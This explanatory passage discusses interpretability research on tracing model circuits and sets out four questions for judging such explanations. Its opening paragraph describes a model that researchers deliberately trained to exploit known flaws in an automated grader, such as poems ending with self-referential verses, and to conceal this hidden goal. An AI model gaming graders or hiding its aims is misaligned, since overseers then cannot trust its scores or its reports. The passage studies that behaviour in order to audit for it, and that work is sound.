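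Lindsey and colleagues write that if their method found no sign of a dangerous goal in a model, this should reassure people only slightly, because there would be a good chance that it had missed the problem. A positive finding is more informative. They examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in an automatic grader and to conceal this. For example, the grader gave higher scores to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features for such flaws cut the chance that the model would start such a verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. However, the researchers knew about the hidden goal in advance, which made this much easier than a real audit.

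### The four questions

1. Does the explanation match the system's outputs? The general replacement for the 18-layer model does on half of the test prompts. The corrected replacement for a single prompt always does, but only because error nodes make up the difference.
2. Does it predict interventions? The graphs predict many broad effects, such as "Sacramento" in place of "Austin", but become unreliable over many layers. Haiku's description of carrying the 1 fits the experiments on its addition poorly.
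3. Do incompatible rivals do as well? In the hand-built network, a circuit that skips a step matches all 16 outputs, and changing one intermediate value refutes it. For Gemma's recital of a licence, two kinds of transcoder still give competing accounts.
4. How much behaviour does it leave out? Most of it. About three-quarters of the prompts yielded no satisfying insight. In one example graph for the 18-layer model, researchers could trace 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error nodes.
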